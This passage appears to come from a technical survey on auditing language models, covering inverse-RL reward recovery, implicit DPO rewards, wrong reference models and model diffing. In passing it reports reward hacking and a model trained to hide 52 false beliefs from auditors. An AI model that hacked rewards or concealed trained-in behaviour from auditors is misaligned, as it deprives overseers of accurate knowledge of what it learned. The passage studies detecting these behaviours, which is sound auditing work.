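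In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to recover the reward from two tiny Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They used RL to make the models less toxic, then fitted a reward with a single trainable layer on top of the base model's internal representations. Their method therefore needs the base model's weights as well as its outputs. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

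These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. In a small demonstration, the researchers used the RL-trained model's non-toxic outputs as good examples and the earlier model's toxic outputs as bad ones. In the main experiments, they fitted the reward on a pool with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic sentences. Both set-ups assumed that toxicity was what mattered, which an auditor investigating an unknown reward wouldn't know.

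Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. For the 70-million-parameter model, this reduced the rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original RL. The recovered reward also matched the original for the larger model, but the original had only reduced the rate from 23.7% to 22.2%. When the original RL had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Inverse RL assumes that the trained model is good at getting its reward, so it can't recover the reward from a model that isn't.

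Their results also show non-identifiability in practice. The researchers saved the fitted reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of the 60 versions had similarly high classification scores, but some of these put heavy penalties on toxic text and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose whichever version suits the task, but an auditor needs to find the reward the developer used.

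Two papers from October 2025, by an overlapping team, try to narrow the choice of reward. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the pairs that the fitted reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. A second scoring component has to separate these pairs by a wider margin. The method uses outputs from the base model, and the researchers collected 20,000 pairs for each of four models with between 135 million and 410 million parameters. One variant finds the difficult pairs using true toxicity labels. The other uses only the fitted reward's scores, so it is the only variant an auditor without labels could use.

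The variant without labels was better at classification than standard inverse RL but worse at recovering the reward. Its F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.77 and 0.80 with two different fitting objectives, compared with 0.75 and 0.76 for standard inverse RL. The researchers also measured the distance between the recovered scores and the true ones after removing differences in scale and offset, where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum. The distances were 0.69 and 0.71 for standard inverse RL, 0.67 and 0.63 for the variant with labels, and 0.85 and 0.82 for the variant without labels. Patel and colleagues write that the variant without labels had the lowest error, but their results table shows that it had the highest.

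A reward can therefore separate toxic from non-toxic text well and still poorly approximate the score used to train the model. Patel and colleagues prove that their extra requirements reduce the number of rewards that fit the data, but any added requirement does that, and it may exclude the true reward along with the false ones. On some prompts the baseline's response was better, and requiring the fitted reward to favor the other response by a wide margin moves it further from the true reward. Still, a model retrained on the failure-aware reward gave toxic responses about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard inverse RL and 4% for the true reward.

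*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a range of plausible rewards instead of one. The method starts from a broad distribution over possible rewards, then updates it on five batches of paired outputs from an RL-trained model and its baseline. The models ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. For the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the average recovered reward scored the RL-trained model's response higher than the baseline's in 75% and 77% of toxicity pairs, and in about 73% of helpfulness pairs. A perfect score may be impossible because both models write something harmless on many prompts.

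The distribution became much narrower over the five rounds, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. For the 1-billion-parameter model, pairwise accuracy was 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five. Retraining revealed a difference between the rewards that pairwise accuracy had not. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by writing broken fragments such as "Edit. And". This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote coherent text and were about as non-toxic as those trained on the true reward.

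The most useful product of this method for an auditor may be its measure of uncertainty, which shows where the recovered reward shouldn't be trusted. A single best estimate can't do this. Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and tested whether different signals could pick out the resulting responses. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen response to an altered prompt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen response to a clean one. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, barely above chance, and the average recovered reward scored 0.63 to 0.70. The amount of disagreement among the plausible rewards scored 0.86 to 0.88.

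Any fitted reward has to score text unlike the text it was fitted to. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that even a small rewording produces a sequence that a reward model has probably never seen, and that scores can vary substantially as a result.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported the closest match to a known reward in this group. For each prompt, they mixed one response from the RL-trained model with four from the baseline and trained a separate network to pick out the odd one. The baseline's probabilities and Z(x) cancel. With enough data, the best possible score for this task is the log-ratio between the two models plus a constant for each prompt. The method therefore uses only samples to estimate the quantity that the DPO formula computes from probabilities, and it can be read as a reward only under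 the same conditions.

A method for recovering the reward was tested on five public reward models, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model each time. Rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairwise choices. The correlation was 0.79 with 5,000 pairs and 0.89 with 50,000, after which more data helped less. GPT-4 also compared answers from new models trained on the recovered rewards with answers from the original RL models. The new models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

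Beigi and colleagues then broke the recovered reward into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. In a test case where the reward favoured long answers, they found 22 suspicious features and sorted them into wordiness, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding. Such a list is much closer to an audit finding than a correlation is. But the method finds suspicious features by comparing them with roughly 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking, so the auditor must already suspect a particular kind of hacking.

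| Study | Models | Needs a baseline? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70M and 410M | Yes, including its weights | 84% and 89% accuracy on toxicity labels |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 410M | Yes, outputs | Without labels, better classification but greater distance from the true reward |
| Bou and colleagues | Several, 70M to 8B | Yes, outputs | 75% to 77% of toxicity pairs and 73% of helpfulness pairs ranked correctly for Llama models |
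| Beigi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Yes, outputs | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true reward |

All four studies used their own RL runs, so the exact baseline was available, and every run included a KL penalty. None of the studies tested recovery with a wrong baseline, after several stages of post-training, or after RL without a KL penalty. The results show that recovery can work under good conditions on models of up to 8 billion parameters, but auditors of large commercial models will rarely have those conditions.

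### A reward inside every model?

One line of research appears to remove the need for a baseline. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a reward, which they call the endogenous reward. Pretraining and SFT both teach a model to imitate text. If the writers of that text were pursuing some reward nearly optimally, inverse RL can recover that reward from their writing. Li and colleagues prove that next-token prediction solves one version of this inverse RL problem.

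Their token-level formula adds the value of the text so far to the log-probability of the next token, and subtracts the value of the text after that token. When summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs. What remains is

endogenous reward = α·log π(y|x) + V(x)

Here α is a scale factor and V(x) depends only on the prompt. V(x) also cancels when the auditor compares two responses to the same prompt, so the endogenous reward ranks them by log-probability, or how likely the model is to write them. Li and colleagues interpret the reward in much the same way, saying that a response that occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

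In both invented runs, the final model gave praise 60% of the time, criticism 30% and a change of subject 10%. Its endogenous reward ranks them in that order, even in run B, where RL had cut praise from 80%. The endogenous reward is the implicit reward from the DPO formula when the reference model is an imaginary one that assigns equal probability to every response of a given length. It combines everything the model learned in pretraining, SFT and RL, without separating out what post-training added.

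Li and colleagues say that the true reward can't be recovered, even with complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour. They prove instead that, when responses are compared, the true preference probabilities and the recovered ones differ by at most αHε/2, where H is the response length in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities for any token. If α is 1 and ε is only 0.01, the bound for a 500-token response is 2.5. Two sets of probabilities can't differ by more than 1 on this measure, so the guarantee is uninformative for responses of ordinary length.

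The experiments don't isolate pretraining either, because Li and colleagues ran the reward benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. In a separate experiment, they used a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and RL on its own endogenous reward raised its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. This is evidence that the signal is useful for training, but it doesn't show what any developer rewarded.

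The endogenous reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt, so the reward an auditor recovers partly reflects the prompt they chose. Li and colleagues gave the same model different system prompts and tested each version on preference pairs from several fields. The model chose the preferred response in 77% of academic pairs with an academic prompt, but in only 32% of the same pairs with a literature and art prompt.

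Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. This holds for any set of next-token probabilities, including those of a network with random weights, so finding such a reward is not evidence that anyone trained the model on it. *LC-ERD* (2026) tries to narrow the possibilities to one by choosing the smallest reward that fits the data. That rule makes the answer unique, but a developer had no reason to follow it when designing the reward.

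The endogenous reward is more informative when the auditor has the starting checkpoint as well as the final model. The auditor can then subtract the starting model's log-probability for a response from the final model's. The difference is the log-ratio, which leaves out what the two models have in common.

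## Measuring the error from a wrong reference model

Subtracting the starting model's log-probabilities isolates the effect of a training stage only if the auditor has the right starting model. Many auditors don't, and have to use a substitute reference model. The resulting error has an exact formula.

### The size of the error

Take two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂. The margin between them is the implicit reward of y₁ minus the implicit reward of y₂. With π for the final model and π_ref for the true reference,

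margin = β·[ log( π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁) ) − log( π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂) ) ]

An auditor with a substitute, q, writes q wherever π_ref appears. Subtracting the true margin from the auditor's estimate leaves

error = β·[ log( π_ref(y₁)/q(y₁) ) − log( π_ref(y₂)/q(y₂) ) ]

Here is an invented example with β at 0.1. The entries are log-probabilities.

| Model | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ minus y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | −40 | −45 | +5 |
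| True reference | −48 | −47 | −1 |
| Substitute | −41 | −49 | +8 |

Training raised the log-probability of y₁ by 8 and that of y₂ by 2, so the true margin is 0.1 × (8 − 2) = +0.6. The increases measured from the substitute are 1 and 4, so the estimated margin is 0.1 × (1 − 4) = −0.3. The error formula gives the same difference, 0.1 × (−7 − 2) = −0.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with the true reward would choose y₁ 65% of the time. The auditor would estimate 43% and report that training favoured y₂.

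The last column of the table gives each model's lead for y₁. The true margin is β times the difference between the final model's lead and the reference's lead. The error is β times the difference between the reference's lead and the substitute's. The error doesn't depend on the final model, so studying that model more closely can't reduce the error.

A substitute can be far off on both responses and still give the right margin, as long as it is off by the same amount in the same direction on each. If it gave y₁ a log-probability of −68 and y₂ −67, each 20 below the true reference, y₁ minus y₂ would still be −1 and the error would be zero.

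In the example, the final model's lead is +5, so any substitute with a lead below +5 would have given the right sign, whatever the value of β.

Small differences in token probability add up over a long response. Suppose the substitute makes every token of a 500-token y₁ about 2% more likely than the reference does, and gives y₂ the same probability. The error is then −0.1 × 500 × 0.02 = −1.0, which is larger in magnitude than the true margin in the example. An auditor checking individual token probabilities would probably not notice a 2% difference.

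### An earlier checkpoint in the same lineage

The most natural substitute is an ancestor, often the public base model. Its error is easy to interpret because log-ratios add along a lineage:

log( π_RL/π_base ) = log( π_RL/π_SFT ) + log( π_SFT/π_base )

Suppose the substitute in the table is the base model, the true reference is the SFT checkpoint, and the final model comes from RL. SFT moved the lead from +8 to −1, a change of −9. RL then moved it from −1 to +5, a change of +6. The net change is −3, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the auditor's −0.3. This figure is wrong as an estimate of RL's reward margin, but it is correct if the auditor labels it as the combined result of SFT and RL.

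The total doesn't correspond to a reward that anyone used, though. At its optimum, each stage with a KL penalty adds its reward margin divided by its own β, so a lightly penalized stage contributes more for the same margin. Suppose the reward margin of y₁ over y₂ was +0.5 in DPO, with β = 0.1, and −0.1 in RL, with β = 0.01. DPO adds 5 to the total and RL subtracts 10, so y₂ appears to be favoured overall, even though DPO's reward preferred y₁ by five times as much as RL's preferred y₂. An SFT stage also shifts the total, although it has no reward or β.

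An ancestor works well as a substitute when the skipped stages hardly changed the model's lead on the pairs under study. A short SFT run on mathematics might barely change the lead between a polite refusal and a blunt one, but an SFT run with 90,000 safety prompts would noticeably change it. The auditor can't check this without the missing checkpoint, but a description of the skipped stage's data gives some idea of which comparisons may be unreliable.

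### A base model from another family

For a model with no publicly released earlier checkpoint, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3, an auditor might use a similar base model from another developer. The error from the skipped stages remains, and the difference between the two base models adds to it. If y₁ quotes a software licence that appeared thousands of times in one model's pretraining data but rarely in the other's, the gap in log-probability could be much larger than any effect of alignment training.

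The estimate quickly becomes unreliable as the borrowed model's errors grow. For a rough calculation, suppose training raised the lead by 6, as in the example, and the borrowed model's errors in the lead follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If their standard deviation is 6, the estimate has the wrong sign 16% of the time. This rises to 31% at a standard deviation of 12 and 46% at 60, which is only slightly better than chance.

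Lambert and colleagues got near-random accuracy when they used a similar but wrong base model, which is consistent with the bad end of that range. They describe the test in one sentence in an appendix, without scores or model names. The result is good evidence that a plausible substitute can fail completely, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

An auditor who correctly identifies the parent may still have the wrong reference, because a developer can use another model. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter SFT models with DPO, using either the SFT model itself or one of two stronger chat models as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score for each combination.

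| Model in training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model built on Mistral 7B | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tülu 2 7B, built on Llama 2 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with the stronger reference from its own broad family. These scores measure chat quality, not the error in a recovered reward. But they give developers a reason to pick a reference other than the parent model, and an auditor couldn't detect that choice by testing weight ancestry. Tülu 2 and Llama 3 also use different tokenizers, so an auditor can't compare them token by token, but can still compare the total log-probability each assigns to a whole response.

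### No reference at all

An auditor who has only the final weights can leave the reference out and rank responses by log π, as the endogenous reward does. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, describe this as setting π_ref to 1 for every response. The score then has two parts:

β·log π(y) = β·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β·log π_ref(y)

The first term is the implicit reward, and the second is the true reference's log-probability, which depends heavily on the response's length and how ordinary its wording is. In the worked example, leaving out the reference gives 0.1 × 5 = +0.5, much closer to the true +0.6 than the substitute's −0.3. This is only because the true reference happened to assign the two responses nearly equal log-probabilities.

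Longer responses tend to score lower because every extra token adds another negative number to the total. If two responses of 100 and 200 tokens both average −0.5 per token, their totals are −50 and −100. With β at 0.1, the shorter one scores 5 units of reward higher, a gap about eight times the true margin in the example. With a real reference, most of this difference would cancel, because the reference would also give the longer response a much lower total. Dividing each total by its length removes the length penalty but still rewards common phrasing.

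The most direct measurements come from 2024, when Lambert and colleagues tested 14 DPO models on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. Guessing scores 50%. Without the reference, the models' average scores fell by 4.5 to 18.0 percentage points. Developers have long since replaced these models, and although the formula applies to any model, the size of the drop may differ for newer ones. The table shows the changes for six of the tested models.

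| Model | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | −18.0 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 13B | −15.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | −15.6 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −9.8 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | −7.9 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | −4.5 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

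Safety scores fell for all 14 models, and ten lost more than 25 points. Nous Hermes 2 scored about 82 on safety with its reference but lost 48.7 points without it. The resulting score of about 33 is far below guessing, which means the model usually ranks the worse response higher. In most of these safety tests, the better response refuses a dangerous or offensive request and the worse one complies. An auditor who scored this model without its reference could conclude that training had rewarded compliance when it had rewarded refusal.

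The length penalty probably isn't the main cause. Lambert and colleagues designed the benchmark so that the better response is about as long as the worse one or shorter, which should help a score that favours short answers. Something else in the reference model's log-probabilities, perhaps higher values for ordinary wording, seems to have outweighed that advantage.

Reasoning scores, by contrast, rose for 11 of the 14 models. Many of the reasoning pairs are two nearly identical programs, one with a bug, so the effects of length and style mostly cancel. The reference model probably already assigned a higher probability to the correct program, in which case adding the reference log-probability back into the score would help.

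Without a reference model, Qwen1.5 7B gained 35.8 points on ordinary chat, and the 14- and 72-billion-parameter versions gained 30.7 and 25.1. With a reference, all three had scored only between about 54 and 62, when most other DPO models scored above 90. Lambert and colleagues had to guess the reference model because Qwen didn't name it in its documentation. A bad guess would explain both the low scores and the improvement when the reference was removed, although nobody outside Qwen can confirm that. If the guess was wrong, the small average loss for these models understates how far their scores would fall without the true reference.

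Leaving out the reference also did less harm than using the wrong one. The 14 models averaged between 60 and 67 without a reference and roughly 50 with the wrong base model. A trained model's log-probabilities reflect some general knowledge about good answers. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities may remove much of that knowledge without isolating what the training stage added.

RM-Bench is a harder test. GPT-4o wrote most of both the good and the bad responses, and many of the bad ones contain only a subtle error. Each response comes in three versions (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) so that a scorer can't do well on style alone. Liu and colleagues took Tülu 2.5 models trained with DPO on four preference datasets and scored them with and without their reference, Tülu 2 13B. They also scored ordinary reward models trained on the same data.

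| Preference data | DPO without reference | Ordinary reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

The DPO models beat the ordinary reward models on all four datasets when the reference was included. Removing it made them lose on all four, and two fell below 50%. The drop ranged from 6.3 points for StackExchange to 14.2 for Nectar. All four models have the same reference, so the size of the drop depends on the training as well as on the reference.

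### When leaving out the reference does no harm

Yuan, Li and colleagues got a very different result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to tell correct mathematics solutions from incorrect ones, using the log-ratio as the score. The training set had 33,000 problems with eight solutions each. To test a model, they had it choose one of up to 64 solutions to each of 500 new problems. The model scored every step of a solution, and the lowest step score became the score for the whole solution.

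The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when the model chose from 64 solutions.

| Solutions written by | A single solution | Chosen by the reference alone | Chosen with the reference | Chosen without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 9.6 | 18.4 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 44.6 | 52.2 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 63.2 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

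Removing the reference lowered the score by one point in one case and raised it by up to a point in the others. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because the reference had already been through preference training. Used alone, the reference was clearly better than taking a single solution. Both models may find a good step likely and a bad step unlikely, so subtracting the reference lowers the good step's score and raises the bad step's.

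The two-part formula explains this result and the losses on the other benchmarks. Leaving out the reference model adds that model's own ranking of the responses to the implicit reward. This does harm when the reference model ranks the responses badly, but not when it ranks them well, as Llama 3.1 did with mathematics solutions.

The two SFT models that Liu, Liu and Cohan used as references ranked responses badly, giving the better response in a preference dataset a higher probability only about 44% of the time. After DPO with β at 0.1, the implicit reward ranked 72% of the pairs correctly for the Mistral-based model and 77% for Tülu 2. Without a reference, the trained models' log-probabilities ranked only 50% and 46% correctly, so they gave almost no sign that the training had worked.

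The gap narrowed as β fell. At β = 0.01, both models ranked about 61% of pairs correctly without a reference and about 75% with one. At β = 0.005, they ranked 70% and 68% correctly without a reference. A smaller β lets the model move further from its reference, so training accounts for more of the final log-probability. Suppose fitting the preference data takes a reward margin of 0.5. The preferred response's log-probability lead over the rejected one then has to rise by 5 when β is 0.1 and by 100 when β is 0.005. If the lead under the reference is −20, the final lead would be −15 at β = 0.1 and +80 at β = 0.005, so only the model trained with the smaller β would rank the pair correctly without a reference.

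An auditor can't assume that a developer used a very small β. The developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both used 0.1, the setting at which the reference mattered most, and at 0.005 the Tülu 2 model in this experiment stopped producing usable text. β also doesn't explain the mathematics result, because Yuan and colleagues used 0.05, and at that setting the models in the other study ranked only about half of the pairs correctly without a reference.

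All of these tests are limited for auditing because they measure how often a score picks the response a benchmark labels as better, not how well it recovers the reward from one training stage. A score computed without a reference model might choose correct mathematics because the model learned mathematics in pretraining. That doesn't matter to someone choosing answers, but an auditor who credited the ability to the preference stage would be wrong, even if the score had perfect accuracy on the benchmark.

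### Spotting a wrong reference

An experiment in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?* (Yao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that auditors shouldn't expect a bad substitute reference model to produce obviously strange results. The paper studies services that combine a public base model with a private adapter, a small set of extra or changed weights that customizes it. The auditor runs the base model locally, sends it the same inputs as the service, and infers the kind of adapter from the differences in output.

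They then kept the service fixed and altered only the auditor's copy of the base. One version stored its weights at lower precision, another used a different tokenizer, and others had 25 or 100 extra steps of pretraining. These changes increased the typical difference between the service's outputs and the auditor's by at most 19%. A detector trained to recognize a mismatched base scored an AUC of about 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. With other sets of features, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.50.

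The experiment used BERT, a small, older model, to sort sentence pairs into categories rather than write text. It shows that a slightly wrong base can go undetected in the kind of output comparison an outside auditor would make. Every altered copy was still closely related to the right base, so the result doesn't show that an auditor would miss a base from another model family.

Yao and colleagues found that the auditor identified the general type of adapter correctly every time, whichever copy of the base model it used. It estimated the adapter's size less reliably, with 71% accuracy using the exact base and between 63% and 82% using the altered copies. A mismatched base is more likely to distort reward margins than a choice among a few adapter types, because small errors accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

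Low accuracy on preference data isn't a reliable sign of a wrong reference model either. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can match responses to users who want different styles. The DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, used as an implicit reward, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 62.7% for the separate Tülu 3 reward model. They didn't try other references, so the gap could come from the reference, DPO or the task. An auditor who sees a similar score can't tell which from the score alone.

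### Trying several references

When the lineage is unclear, an auditor should run the analysis with every plausible parent, and can do the same for reward margins. The candidates might be a documented parent, another SFT release from the same developer, and the base model. The auditor chooses the response pairs before seeing any results, then scores each pair with the final model and every candidate. The prompt format and numerical precision should be the same throughout, so that differences in set-up don't add errors.

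Each pair now has several estimated margins. The auditor reports the lowest and highest, and does not say which response training favoured if they have opposite signs. In the following invented results, β is 0.1 and the middle columns show each model's lead for y₁.

| Pair | Final model | SFT release | Earlier SFT release | Base model | Range of margins | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −1 | 0 | +8 | −0.3 to +0.6 | Abstain |
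| B | +12 | +2 | +3 | +5 | +0.7 to +1.0 | Favoured y₁ |
| C | −4 | +1 | −1 | +3 | −0.7 to −0.3 | Favoured y₂ |

Two of the three candidates agree on pair A, but the auditor should not take a majority vote, because the SFT releases are closely related and likely to be wrong in the same way. Averaging the margins is no better, because at most one of these candidates is the true reference. The auditor should also not add unrelated models for completeness. They would widen the range until the auditor abstained on almost every pair, and they would provide no information about the real training run.

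The range covers only the listed candidates, and the true reference may be a checkpoint that the developer never released. The leads show how far that checkpoint would have to be from the candidates to overturn a finding. For pair B, its lead would have to be above +12, which is 7 above the highest candidate's lead of +5. For pair C, its lead would have to be below −4, which is 3 below the lowest candidate's lead of −1. The finding for pair B is therefore safer, and the report should give both distances.

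Auditors usually care more about a tendency, such as whether training favoured flattery, than about any single pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces random errors. If a substitute's lead is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 12, the average over 1,000 independent pairs is off by only about 0.4, or 0.04 units of reward with β at 0.1. Averaging doesn't reduce a consistent error. If the skipped SFT stage cut the lead for flattering answers by 9 on every pair, using the base model as the reference leaves an error of −0.9 in the average margin, however many pairs the auditor tests. The auditor should therefore calculate the average margin with each candidate reference model and make no claim about direction if those averages differ in sign.

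Choosing pairs carefully also reduces the error. Two answers that differ only in one flattering sentence share most of their text, so much of the disagreement between the true reference and the substitute cancels. Pairing answers of similar length gives some protection against the length effect, which matters most when the auditor has no reference at all.

An auditor can test the whole procedure on a lineage whose reference model is known, such as Olmo 3, where the starting checkpoint for the DPO stage is public. The auditor first calculates the margins with that checkpoint, then sets it aside and repeats the analysis with the base model and other public checkpoints. It is worth publishing the share of pairs for which the procedure gave a result and the share of those results that had the right sign. A procedure that gives results for 40% of the pairs is useful for an audit if nearly all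 of them are right, but one that gives results for 90% is not if a third of them are wrong. The test lets the auditor find this out before applying the procedure to a model whose reference is missing.

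## Comparing two models to find what training changed

Model diffing searches for any difference between two models, usually from before and after some training. Reward margins, by contrast, test only the preferences that an auditor thought to write down as pairs of responses. An auditor who never imagined that a model had started recommending risky investments wouldn't write a pair about it.

Researchers mostly test these methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour, so it is easy to check whether a method found it. Most organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on data about a single subject, which makes the behaviour easier to find.

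| What the auditor compares | Access needed to both models | What the comparison produces |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Ordinary API | Descriptions of differences in behaviour |
| Logits | A score for every possible next token | Words or passages that training made more likely |
| Activations | Weights | Words and text linked to the average internal change |
| Learned features | Weights, plus computing power to train a dictionary | Separate internal features that changed |
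| Weights | Weights | The main directions in which each layer changed |

### Comparing responses

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two models using only ordinary API access. They sent both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, a language model read the two responses and listed how they differed. They then grouped similar differences into clusters, and a language model summarized each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more dangerous advice". Each hypothesis names the model that showed the behavior in most of the cluster's differences.

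A judge model then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts where the behaviour distinguishes the two responses, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts where it is right about which model shows the behaviour more. A single combined score would hide the difference between a rare but consistent behaviour and a common one that barely favours either model. For example, a behaviour that appears on 10 prompts, always in model A, gives model A a lead of 10. So does one that appears on all 500 prompts and favours model A by 255 to 245, but that lead could easily be chance.

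One test used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The method found that the model gave harmful advice, with a frequency of 3.4% and an accuracy of 100%. It also found that the model's responses had become much shorter. The researchers measured an average of 68 tokens, compared with 496 before fine-tuning.

The method failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned to assume its user was a woman. It found real side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken responses, but missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to the prompts used, few of which gave it any reason to. An auditor who suspected something about gender could write better prompts, but would again be testing a guess. The researchers say that nobody has tested these methods hard enough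 for a safety audit to rely on them alone.

### Comparing scores for the next token

Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can reveal changes that hardly ever affect the token the model chooses. In the method of Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, both models read the same text, and the auditor calculates the following for every token v after every context x:

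Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_FT(x) − ℓᵛ_B(x)

Here ℓ is the logit, FT is the fine-tuned model and B is the model before fine-tuning. This difference equals the token's log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every token in that context. Both quantities therefore rank tokens in the same order, so log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary would work just as well as logits.

The text can be ordinary web pages unrelated to the fine-tuning. With the suggested settings, the auditor takes the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 passages, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context, the auditor picks the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. The final list contains the tokens picked most often.

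Suppose fine-tuning on baking documents raised the probability of "cake" in the middle of a sentence about tax from one in ten million to one in 100,000. Nobody would notice this by sampling responses, but the log-ratio is log(100), or about 4.6, which could easily put "cake" among the top 100 tokens for that context. If the same thing happens in thousands of contexts, "cake" will be near the top of the final list.

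The two models must have the same tokenizer, or the auditor can't match their tokens. A second version of the method separates the list into groups of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments. One group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

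They also tested a Llama 3.3 70B model built for an auditing game. It had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. A single pass over ordinary text revealed tokens tied to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matches a belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Spanish and multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief about responses in Spanish. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of text.

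The researchers matched tokens against a list of the 52 beliefs, which an auditor wouldn't have. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" would know which programming language to ask about, but not that the model believes reward models penalize one particular feature of it. "Math" and "Tech" also count as matches, though almost any post-training could produce them. The result is better described as finding a third of the subjects than a third of the beliefs. That would still save an auditor a lot of searching.

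Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the difference to write text instead of a list of tokens. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, scores each possible next token as

(1 + β)·log p_FT − β·log p_B

This β sets how strongly to exaggerate the difference between the models and is unrelated to the KL coefficient. To keep the text readable, the method excludes any token less than a tenth as probable as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. It also omits the usual chat formatting and starts from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The" or "In". With so little context, the model tends to write about whatever the fine-tuning emphasized.

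The test covered 20 organisms, made by training four models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on synthetic documents containing false facts about five subjects. A language model read 50 generated passages from each organism and described what the organism had learned. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5, with 4 requiring at least two exact details, such as names or numbers. The average score was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 organisms. Exaggerating the difference mattered most for the largest model, Qwen3 32B, whose average score fell from 3.49 to 1.82 without exaggeration (β = 0).

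Many of the recovered passages quoted a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who doesn't exist. The model that generated the training documents had made her up, and she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents on four of the five subjects. The comparison can therefore recover details that nobody meant to teach. But on the fifth subject, baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the recovered passages, so an auditor can't use how often a detail appears in the passages to estimate how common it was in the training data.

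This method also needs the full set of scores from both models. Brzozowski and colleagues note that it doesn't work with an API that returns only the few most likely tokens.

### Comparing activations

With both sets of weights, an auditor can compare what happens inside the models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their method the Activation Difference Lens. It subtracts one model's activations from the other's:

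δ_ℓ,j = h^ft_ℓ,j − h^base_ℓ,j

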